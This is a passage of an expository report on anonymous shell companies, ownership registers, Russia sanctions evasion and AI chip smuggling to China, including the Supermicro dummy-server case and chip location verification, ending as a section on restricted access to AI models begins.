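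The firms ignored 4,365 of the emails and refused 747. In 1,418 cases they offered a company but asked for identification, and in 616 they offered one with no identification required. Those 616 offers made up 22 percent of the replies and, by the researchers' calculation, 8.7 percent of all approaches. The lower figure is the chance that a single email would get such an offer.

Missing replies are hard to interpret, because a firm may have ignored an email that looked suspicious or may never answer foreigners. Refusal rates varied little between risky and harmless customers, so the researchers think suspicion explains only a minority of the missing replies.

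### Stricter offshore than onshore

Formation firms in offshore financial centres were the least likely to offer a company without identification, despite the centres' reputation for selling secrecy. A customer would have had to approach more than 25 of them, on average, to get such an offer, compared with about 12 firms in developing countries and about ten in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

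American firms ignored 78 percent of the emails, probably because so many of them serve only domestic customers. Of their 660 replies, 274 offered a company without identification, and only 62 asked for any documents. The American firms that answered were far laxer than those elsewhere. But because so few answered, about 9 percent of all emails to American firms led to an offer without identification, which is close to the world average.

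Political pressure may explain the contrast. From about 2000, rich countries pushed offshore centres to tighten their laws, and by 2015 many had stricter rules on paper than most of the countries that had pushed them. Findley and colleagues compared an index of each country's laws in 2010 with the behaviour of its formation firms. The laws mattered, but they accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation.

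FATF's official ratings were a worse guide to how firms behaved. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed part of the same experiment and found that a country's rating on company ownership explained less than 4 percent of the variation in what its firms did, and its ratings on two related rules explained almost none. A bank would therefore have learned very little from a country's good rating about how carefully anyone had checked the owner of a company there.

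### The same test ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. The published percentages do not add up to exactly 100.

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer, certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Offer, uncertified identification accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
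| Offer, no identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

Findley and colleagues warn that the two samples differ, because the second search for firms was more thorough and the industry had changed. For example, Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose leaked files became the Panama Papers, had closed. The researchers also think the rise from 8.7 to 10 percent may be too small to support strong conclusions.

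If the second search found more firms that never answer foreigners, those firms would have lowered the failure rate rather than contributed to the rise. But nobody knows how the other changes in the sample affected the rate, so the safe conclusion is that ten years of new ownership rules brought no visible improvement.

### Customers who should have looked risky

FATF tells gatekeepers to look harder at risky customers. The first experiment tested whether formation firms did so. The table shows the share of emails for each profile that brought an offer that required no identification, as reported in Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*.

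| Customer's profile | Firms outside the United States | American firms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 5.7% |

A corrupt background made almost no difference to how firms responded. The terrorism profile had an effect too large to put down to chance, but mainly because some firms avoided the risk by not replying. Outside the United States, the share of firms that didn't reply rose from 45 percent for the harmless customer to 58 percent for the terrorism profile. The firms that did reply were hardly any stricter with the risky customer, with 37 percent asking for certified identification, compared with 34 percent for the harmless one.

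The same three researchers then tested banks in an experiment called Banking Bad, this time using real companies they had incorporated. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, companies in the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented tax havens, and companies in Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented corruption. A trust and a company in Pakistan represented a risk of terrorist financing. Companies in Australia and New Zealand served as the harmless comparison.

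Research assistants wrote to about 5,000 banks under their own names to ask for an account and a list of the documents required. The emails stated a turnover of more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, and half of them added something else, such as a demand for secrecy. The beneficial owner was one of the researchers. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an early draft of the study, reports that the banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7 percent.

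Before releasing the results, the team asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict them. The scholars expected banks to treat risky companies very differently, but most of the differences were small or absent. Banks refused Pakistani companies and those demanding secrecy more often. They asked companies from the two tax havens for the owner's identification less often than they asked the harmless ones, although riskier companies should get more such requests. Turnover made no significant difference.

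The draft called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The abstract of the final version, posted with Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, calls them "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects. The milder wording better fits the reaction to the Pakistani companies.

The researchers think large organizations fall back on routines, so a clerk with a standard list of documents sends it to everyone. FATF's president complained in 2021 that most compliance staff "take a basic tick-box approach". Greed is not a good explanation, since banks did not favour richer customers, and formation firms in the first experiment were no likelier to skip identification when the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

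The results may understate how carefully banks assess risk, because the experiment recorded only their replies to an email. A bank might send every applicant the same list of required documents and assess the risk once it receives them, or it might rely on monitoring the account after opening it. The formation firms have less of an excuse, because many of them sell the company and never see what the customer does with it.

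### Ten chances to find one careless firm

A customer who needs only one company can keep asking until somebody says yes. If each firm fails with the same probability, and independently of the others:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^(number of approaches)

With the first experiment's failure rate of 8.7 percent and ten approaches:

1 − 0.913^10 ≈ 0.60

More than nine in ten approaches failed, but a customer who made ten would have about a 60 percent chance of at least one success. To bring that below 10 percent, each firm would have to let through no more than about one approach in a hundred. A modest improvement by the average firm would therefore change little. Even if firms let through half as many approaches, the customer would still have more than a one-in-three chance.

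The formula assumes that each firm's failure is independent of the others'. This is roughly true if the customer picks ten different firms at random from the whole world, but less true within a country, where firms share laws, regulators and habits. Suppose the failure rate is 4 percent in half of all countries and 13.4 percent in the other half, which keeps the average at 8.7 percent. A customer who picks one country at random and approaches ten firms there succeeds 34 percent of the time in a strict country and 76 percent in a lax one, or 55 percent overall. If every firm in a country followed an identical checklist, approaching a second firm would add almost nothing to the customer's chance of success.

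Clustering helps a customer who already knows which countries are lax. It also means that a regulator gains more by fixing the laxest places than one would expect from the world average.

Gatekeepers can make repeated attempts less likely to succeed by telling each other whom they have refused, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do with export licences. The formation firms in the experiments had no such arrangement, so a consultant who had just been refused by one firm looked like a new customer to the next.

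### What a register adds

An ownership register gives part of the formation firm's job to the state. Every company has to tell a government office who its beneficial owner is. The police can look up the answer, and in some countries so can anyone else. A customer can no longer avoid the question by finding a careless firm, but can still incorporate in a country without a register.

A register that accepts whatever companies file only stores the customer's own statement. The British register once listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. A stranger's plausible name would have been harder to spot than either of these.

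Findley and colleagues point out that the spread of public registers was the main change in ownership policy between their two experiments. They concede that their method could not have detected a benefit from the registers, because it measured whether formation firms asked for documents, not what the state knew. The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence against registers.

Even false entries have some use. Howard Wilkinson, the Danske whistleblower, relied on false accounts that customers had filed at the British register. Nobody at the register had verified the accounts, but the companies had been required to file them, which left a written claim that somebody could compare with the bank's records.

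A register can require a passport, which shows that the person named is real but not that they own or control the company, so a nominee would pass. Some banks leave the same gap. In Banking Bad, about a third of the bank replies requesting identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the real owner's.

### America builds a register and empties it

The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. The act required companies to report their owners to FinCEN starting in January 2024. This requirement covered tens of millions of companies, and court orders interrupted it in late 2024 and early 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

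In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American citizens or companies, and FinCEN exempted domestic companies by an interim rule. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a state must still report, and they have to name only their non-American owners. The exemption depends on where the company was formed, so an American shell company with a foreign owner does not have to file anything.

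Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. They argue that the exemption covers more than 99.9 percent of the companies Congress intended the law to cover and amounts to repealing it, according to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026). The Treasury replies that the reports burden small businesses without enough benefit and that the law allows it to exempt whole classes of companies. The states also want the court to stop the deletion, which FinCEN plans to finish by February 2027. It is unclear whether the agency has begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

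The Act is still in force. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear two challenges, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. American banks must still identify the owners of companies that open accounts. But the register was in full operation so briefly that it offers almost no evidence about whether such registers expose fronts.

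### Britain starts checking identities

Britain, by contrast, requires companies to name their "people with significant control", roughly the beneficial owners, in a register kept by Companies House. The agency's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) includes in this group anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, and anyone who controls the company by other means. In March 2024, Companies House gained powers to query new filings and remove false ones.

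Since 18 November 2025, directors have had to verify their identity before forming a company, and its owners must verify theirs within 14 days of its formation. Existing companies had a year to comply. By 11 November 2026, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements and another 11.4 percent were on a route to compliance or enforcement, according to *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026). Anyone can search the register, including an AI company that bars customers based on who owns them.

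People can verify their identity through a government website or through an authorized formation firm, accountant or solicitor. The second route relies partly on formation firms, and the British ones in the first experiment were among the laxest in the OECD. The authorized firms must be under anti-money-laundering supervision, which should make them more careful than firms picked at random from a web search, and a covert test could measure whether they are.

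### Europe limits access and requires checks

In 2015 the European Union required its members to set up ownership registers, and in 2018 it required them to open the registers to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access because it intruded too far on owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering, and requires the offices that keep the registers to check that the entries are accurate.

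Member states have until July 2027 to put most of the directive into national law, so it is too early to evaluate. As written, it requires more than the British identity check, because an accurate entry must name the real owner, not just a real person. But under the directive, fewer outsiders can spot a false entry as Wilkinson did in the British register.

### Do verified registers expose fronts?

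The British figures are the best available, but they don't count front organizations. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 12 million verified appointments, over 75,000 corrections to personal data and 14,000 inaccurate addresses of people with significant control. A correction might remove a stolen identity or fix a misspelt street name. The agency also cites an estimate that full verification is worth £210 million to £400 million a year in added transparency.

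Enforcement so far has concentrated on people who did not complete the check. The Insolvency Service's first prosecutions, announced in September 2026 in *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*, concerned the duty to verify. A director who ignores reminders may be running a front or may have forgotten about a dormant company. A front with a cooperative nominee would have complied on time and be among the 88.1 percent.

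Identity checks should still stop some fronts, because an invented person cannot pass and a stranger whose name was used without permission is unlikely to take part. Shell companies then cost more, because their users have to pay a willing nominee. Nobody knows how many would pay, and those who gave up would not appear in the register's statistics.

A better measure would be how often companies already exposed by police or banks had registered their real owner, before and after November 2025. The second round of Global Shell Games could also serve as a baseline, because it ended four years before Britain began checking identities. In a third round, besides asking which documents a firm wants, the researchers would need to offer a genuine passport from someone who plainly does not own the company and see whether anyone objects.

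## Sanctions evasion and chip smuggling, 2022 to today

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other allies restricted exports of electronics, machine tools and aircraft parts to Russia. The big manufacturers stopped selling there. Trading companies in Turkey, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia took over much of the business, and some of them were set up after the invasion.

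An order from one of these companies looked ordinary to a seller in Germany or California. The buyer was a registered company, was not on any list of denied parties, and was in a country that was not under embargo. Iraq's buyers had exploited the same weakness in the 1980s. But this time outsiders could buy Russian import records from commercial data firms and see that many of the goods had reached Russia.

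### What customs data revealed

In December 2022 Reuters, working with the think tank RUSI, reported on an Istanbul company called Azu International. Its founder had registered it in March, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and by October it had shipped at least $20 million of electronic components to Russia. The US Treasury sanctioned the company in April 2023.

Two of the simplest anomalies to look for are a founding date just after the invasion and a sudden jump in trade. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that Armenia imported 515 percent more chips and processors from the United States in 2022 than in 2021, and 212 percent more from the European Union. Armenia sent 97 percent of those products on to Russia, according to the US Commerce Department document behind the report.

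Analysts also look for chip purchases or exports that don't fit the company or country making them, such as a freight company buying microprocessors for its own use. Nikkei found that sellers in the Maldives, a holiday destination with no chip industry, had sent Russia more than $50 million worth of American-made semiconductors in the year or so after the invasion.

All these signs have innocent versions. Many Russian technology workers moved to Armenia in 2022, for example, and they needed computers. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) dealt with this problem in *The Eurasian Roundabout*, a study for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. They compared Western exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan with exports of other goods to the same places:

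rerouting effect = growth in sanctioned goods − growth in other goods

Suppose exports of unsanctioned goods to Kyrgyzstan grow by 30 percent because the economy is booming, while exports of sanctioned goods grow by 80 percent. The boom should have raised both by about the same amount, so the extra 50 points probably come from rerouting. The economists found that sanctioned goods did grow faster, but the extra trade was small compared with the direct sales to Russia that had disappeared. The method would overstate rerouting if local demand for sanctioned goods had risen for another reason.

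Economists at the Bank of Finland made a similar comparison using prices. Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters' prices for export-controlled goods rose by an average of 87 percent for Russian buyers, but only 9 percent for similar goods sold elsewhere. Some of that gap could reflect a change in the models Russia bought, but it still suggests that the controls worked partly like a steep tax.

Russia could afford the extra cost of evading export controls. Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* that Russia imported about $8.8 billion worth of the goods most useful on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 percent less than before the restrictions.

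### Parts from the battlefield

Investigators can also work backwards from the weapon. RUSI's *Silicon Lifeline* (2022) examined 27 Russian military systems, including missiles, drones and radios that Ukrainian forces had captured or recovered. It found at least 450 different kinds of foreign-made components, most of them from American companies. At least 80 kinds were subject to American export controls.

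This proves that the parts reached the Russian army, which customs data can't do. It is weaker evidence about evasion after the invasion, because a missile fired in March 2022 contains parts bought earlier, perhaps legally. Many of the components were also ordinary chips used in household appliances. A date code on a chip can show when the factory made it, but not who sold it to Russia.

An investigator tracing a chip has to follow the sales records. The maker may know which distributor bought the batch, and the distributor may know its own customer, but after two or three resales the trail often ends at a company that has closed. In September 2024 a US Senate subcommittee criticized four American chipmakers, AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, for weak oversight of their distributors. The manufacturers had checked their direct customers, but that check is nearly useless against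 a chain of resellers.

### Warning signs for banks and exporters

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, turned the customs anomalies into advice. In June 2022 it issued a joint alert with FinCEN. A second alert in May 2023 named nine customs codes covering the electronics that Russia most needed. It asked banks and exporters to look hard at customers outside the countries that had joined the controls, if a customer:

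- dealt in those goods and had incorporated after 24 February 2022
- had bought none of them before that date but had bought some since
- had bought them before but now wanted far more

A bank can check all of these signs without relying on what the customer claims about the end use. It can compare the founding date in a company register with the purchases in invoices or customs records, which the customer did not write. The alert also listed older signs, including a buyer who refuses to name the end user, a buyer who pays far above the market price, and a shipment with a logistics firm or mail centre as its final recipient.

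The main weakness of these signs is that they go out of date. The first one would miss a company founded in January 2022, and a front that has traded for four years now has a history. Honest electronics dealers also open new businesses in Turkey every month, so an alert based on the founding date alone would run into the same base-rate problem that banks already have.

In September 2023 FinCEN published an analysis of 333 reports that banks filed between June 2022 and July 2023, describing nearly $1 billion in suspicious transactions. These were fewer than one in ten thousand of the suspicious activity reports that American firms filed. BIS used such reports to open investigations, add evidence to existing ones and choose companies for the Entity List, its public list of risky buyers. When a bank reports a payment after the goods have left, the report mostly helps to stop later orders.

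### What an end-use check measures

BIS can send someone to check the buyer before the government approves a sale (a pre-licence check) and to inspect the goods after delivery (a post-shipment verification). Export control officers posted abroad do much of this work, with help from embassy staff and visiting agents. They compare serial numbers with shipping papers, look at the premises and ask what the equipment is for. BIS completed more than 1,500 checks in fiscal 2023, then a record.

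The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for arms exports. It completes a few hundred checks a year, and often a fifth or more have an unfavourable result.

Officials don't choose sites at random, but look for unfamiliar companies, unusual routes, sensitive goods and buyers they have had tips about. The State Department warns in its yearly reports that the results do not represent the arms trade as a whole. An unfavourable result may mean that weapons were diverted, but it may also mean that a company had moved, kept poor records, stored weapons badly or refused to cooperate.

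The two rates can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose buyers divert 100 of 10,000 shipments, and officials check the 200 that look riskiest. Of those 200, 30 were diverted, and the officials recognize 20 of them. They also mark 30 honest buyers as unfavourable because of bad records or a missing office.

unfavourable rate = (20 + 30) ÷ 200 = 25 percent

actual diversion rate = 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1 percent

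The unfavourable rate would rise without any increase in fraud if officials got better at choosing targets, and it would fall if buyers got better at staging inspections. Year-to-year changes are therefore very hard to interpret. A random sample of even a hundred shipments would give Congress information that the present figures can't provide.

A check also needs the host government's consent, and China's commerce ministry had long delayed American visits, sometimes for years. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, BIS can place a company on its Unverified List if the government blocks a check for 60 days. The company then faces extra paperwork and loses some licence exemptions. After another 60 days, BIS can move it to the Entity List. Faced with the threat of its companies losing access, China soon allowed a number of visits, and BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified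 List.

Staffing is the other limit. Grunewald and Fist (2025) noted in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That region became the main route for smuggled AI chips.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Most buyers want servers rather than loose chips. Manufacturers such as the American company Supermicro build these servers around Nvidia's processors.

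In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Steven Chang, and a broker named Willy Sun with diverting such servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the official buyer was a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 had a logistics firm repack servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China, including at least $510 million of servers within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

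Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growth in orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. The staff also asked whether Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. Prosecutors say the defendants responded with false leases, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked to get the holds lifted.

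For the inspections, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which were nonworking physical replicas. Supermicro's own auditors visited one warehouse in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker allegedly putting serial-number labels on some of the same dummies and packing them in the manufacturer's boxes.

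The cameras supplied some of the best evidence, but the prosecutors didn't explain in their announcement what first made the government suspicious, so it would be wrong to credit the inspection with exposing the scheme. The inspection did force the defendants to do something a camera could record, which a document review would not have done.

In October Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the people involved had deceived the company, and its independent directors opened an investigation.

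If the charges are true, the case resembles Danske's Estonian branch more than GAO's invented companies, because the seller's monitoring stopped shipments and insiders with an interest in the sales got them moving again. Preventing anyone on the sales side from influencing a hold or the choice of auditor would have helped more than better rules for spotting odd orders, which would not have made much difference.

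The auditors could also have asked for electricity bills, because replica servers wouldn't use as much power as real ones. An eight-chip server of the kinds named in the indictment costs very roughly $250,000 to $500,000 and draws 10 to 14 kilowatts under full load. On those assumptions, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 to 10,000 servers, which would need roughly 70 to 100 megawatts. Company-1 could have said that the machines were in storage, but few honest buyers leave billions of dollars' worth of hardware unused when it becomes outdated so quickly.

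### A property company and an anonymous tip

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four U.S. residents in a much smaller case that involved no staged equipment (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Two of them controlled Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never taken part in a property deal. Prosecutors say it served as a front to buy Nvidia chips in the United States and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

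A sale between two American companies normally needs no export licence, and export control officers work abroad, so nobody was due to visit Janford. GAO's investigators had found the same gap in 2009, when they bought military components under invented names. Janford's American address also made it look less suspicious than a customer in Hong Kong, though its name should have raised a chip seller's suspicions.

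According to the charges, 400 older Nvidia A100 chips reached China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments involving ten supercomputers and 50 newer chips. The defendants received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. A bank would have had good reason to report a Florida property company that did no property business and received large payments from Chinese buyers, although the charges don't establish that a bank's report started the case.

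Singapore's case began with an anonymous tip, according to its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam. In February 2025 police there charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about where the machines would end up. Shanmugam said the servers were worth about $390 million and had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. The suppliers had relied on the buyers' statements about the end user. Singapore used its fraud law because the alleged lie was an offence there whether or not later shipping the chips broke an American export rule.

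Other prosecutions involve similar routes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. In July, Supermicro denied that the authorities had raided its Taiwan office and said it was cooperating with a Taiwanese inquiry into diverted servers, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026). Taiwanese prosecutors have also indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, Tom's Hardware reports in *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

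### How many chips got through?

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports, advertisements by Chinese sellers and assumptions about how much smuggling reporters miss. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's processors had reached China in the previous three months.

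The Supermicro case gives a rough check on the scale. At eight chips per server and the prices assumed above, Company-1 would have bought 40,000 to 80,000 chips over two years. Prosecutors have not said that all the servers went to China, so this is an upper estimate for one buyer. But if one company could plausibly account for tens of thousands of chips, the bottom of the 2024 range looks too low.

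By the same arithmetic, the $510 million that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks would be around 8,000 to 16,000 chips. One company would then have matched or exceeded, in those weeks, the lowest estimate for all smuggling in 2024. This doesn't disprove the low estimate, because the periods differ and smuggling may have grown in 2025, but it makes it unlikely that the trade prosecutors have been pursuing is marginal.

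### Jensen Huang before the Senate

Nvidia long maintained that there was no evidence that its most advanced chips were being diverted to China. When prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March 2026, Nvidia called enforcement "rigorous and effective", according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*.

Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He told the senators he regretted that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He still said Nvidia had complied with export controls. Two days earlier, House lawmakers had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours.

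NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres. It also reports that Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

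In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would do so, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting them. This may well be true, and a sincere belief matters legally because American export law depends heavily on what a seller knows or has reason to know. But it may still be a weak defence, because it doesn't show that the seller's checks were any good.

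At least five months passed between when Huang learned of the investigation and the ban on sales. An investigation is not proof, and a company that dropped every customer under suspicion would also drop honest ones, as banks have done. But a customer's reluctance to let the seller see its hardware is much stronger evidence. When buyers can resell the product in China at a large premium, it would be reasonable to stop shipments until somebody had counted the chips.

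Nvidia also has a structural problem, because it sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell the servers to somebody else. Huang told senators that Nvidia cannot control how the chips move through the supply chain. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto said she could not tell whether she was hearing wilful blindness or incompetence. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). The letters would show what the government had told the company, which is better evidence than anyone's recollection of what he believed.

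Senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang said he had never given her confidential information. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Elizabeth Warren says the relationship is not the main question. It still matters to the quality of the check, since employees may hesitate to question a customer who is close to the chief executive. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls.

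Five days after the hearing, prosecutors alleged a link between the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, alongside Liaw and Chang. Prosecutors allege that the three conspired to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

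### When barred companies own half

A company on the Entity List can set up a subsidiary with a new name. An exporter that checks the buyer's name against the list will find no match, as happened in 1990 when Iraq's Nassr establishment became TECHCORP. Ownership rules are meant to prevent this by extending the ban to companies that barred parties own.

The US Treasury has had such a rule for financial sanctions since 2008. It now covers any company in which sanctioned parties together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly:

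barred if (sum of barred owners' shares) ≥ 50 percent

If one sanctioned company owns 30 percent of a trading firm and another owns 25 percent, the firm is barred because together they own 55 percent. If the second company cuts its stake to 15 percent, the total falls to 45 percent and the firm is free to trade, although the same people may still run it. Indirect ownership also counts. If a sanctioned company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a trader, the trader is barred, because the two stakes are not multiplied to get 25 percent.

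Britain bars companies that a sanctioned person owns more than 50 percent of or controls in some other way. The control test is harder to evade on paper but also harder for a bank to apply, because control can rest on a private agreement or a family tie.

BIS adopted a similar 50 percent rule for its own lists in September 2025. It covered companies owned by parties on the Entity List, the list of military end users and some sanctions lists. It also told exporters to treat a large minority stake held by a listed party as a warning sign, and to get a licence if they knew of a listed owner but could not determine its share. Exporters objected, correctly, that ownership records in some countries are poor or secret, which is also why front organizations favour those countries.

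The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it in November 2025 for a year and has now extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension with the US-China trade truce. So in December 2026 the Treasury's rule applies but the Commerce Department's does not. A subsidiary of a listed Chinese company can therefore still lawfully buy some controlled goods, unless another rule prohibits the sale.

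The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Exporters and data centres must also investigate whether anyone in China or another country under an American arms embargo owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

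Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies according to where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered. This stops a Chinese group from getting around the rule simply by buying through a Malaysian subsidiary. It would not identify a Malaysian front whose owner on paper is a local nominee. But because that company needs a licence, an official now sees its order before the chips leave and can ask for a check first. A decent front's ownership papers will be in order, so the official will still have to ask about data-centre space, electricity and previous customers.

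### Asking the chip where it is

Chip location verification would get evidence from the hardware. An advanced chip can hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

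maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and gets a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Southern Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. Signals travel more slowly through fibre-optic cables, and equipment adds delay, so the chip is probably much closer than 1,500 kilometres.

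A slow reply from a chip proves very little about its location, because it may come from China or from a badly connected data centre in Malaysia. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) therefore proposed that operators place trusted servers near the main data centres, where a chip that is in its declared location can answer quickly. A relay can add delay but can't remove it, so someone in Shenzhen could not make a chip appear closer to Singapore than it is. The main technical worry is that somebody extracts the chip's key and uses it in a different device. How hard that would be depends on the chip, and finding out would require tests by people trying to break it.

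The dummy servers at Company-1's warehouse would have failed at once, because they contained no working chip to sign the message. A smuggler could keep a real chip switched off, but if thousands of chips didn't respond, inspectors would have a precise list of serial numbers to ask about. At present, inspectors mostly have to choose a warehouse without knowing whether they will find anything there.

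Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some high-risk shipments of AI servers. A tracker can follow a box through a reseller without anyone's cooperation, but it stops being useful when somebody finds it or removes the server from its packaging. Trackers are a cruder tool than a check built into the chip, which could continue for years.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on exported advanced chips. Nvidia has developed its own monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate helps detect and prevent smuggling. When Nvidia described the software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it, and a smuggler presumably would not. Voluntary software could still help if Nvidia or its server makers made it a condition of large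 sales, so that a customer's refusal became a reason to hold the next order.

Nvidia has opposed building remote shutdown controls into its chips, arguing that hackers or hostile governments could misuse them. China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, so foreign customers' distrust is also a commercial problem. The case against location checks is much weaker, because a chip can prove roughly where it is without containing a remote shutdown switch.

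Location verification would help most against diversion like that alleged at Supermicro, in which the buyer's papers and premises were both false. It would not stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, because the chips would be where the buyer had promised.

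## How restricted access to frontier AI models came about, 2022 to today

A company that can't get advanced chips can still pay to use a model that someone else trained on them. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and sends back only the answers, so it can watch what customers do and close an account at any time.

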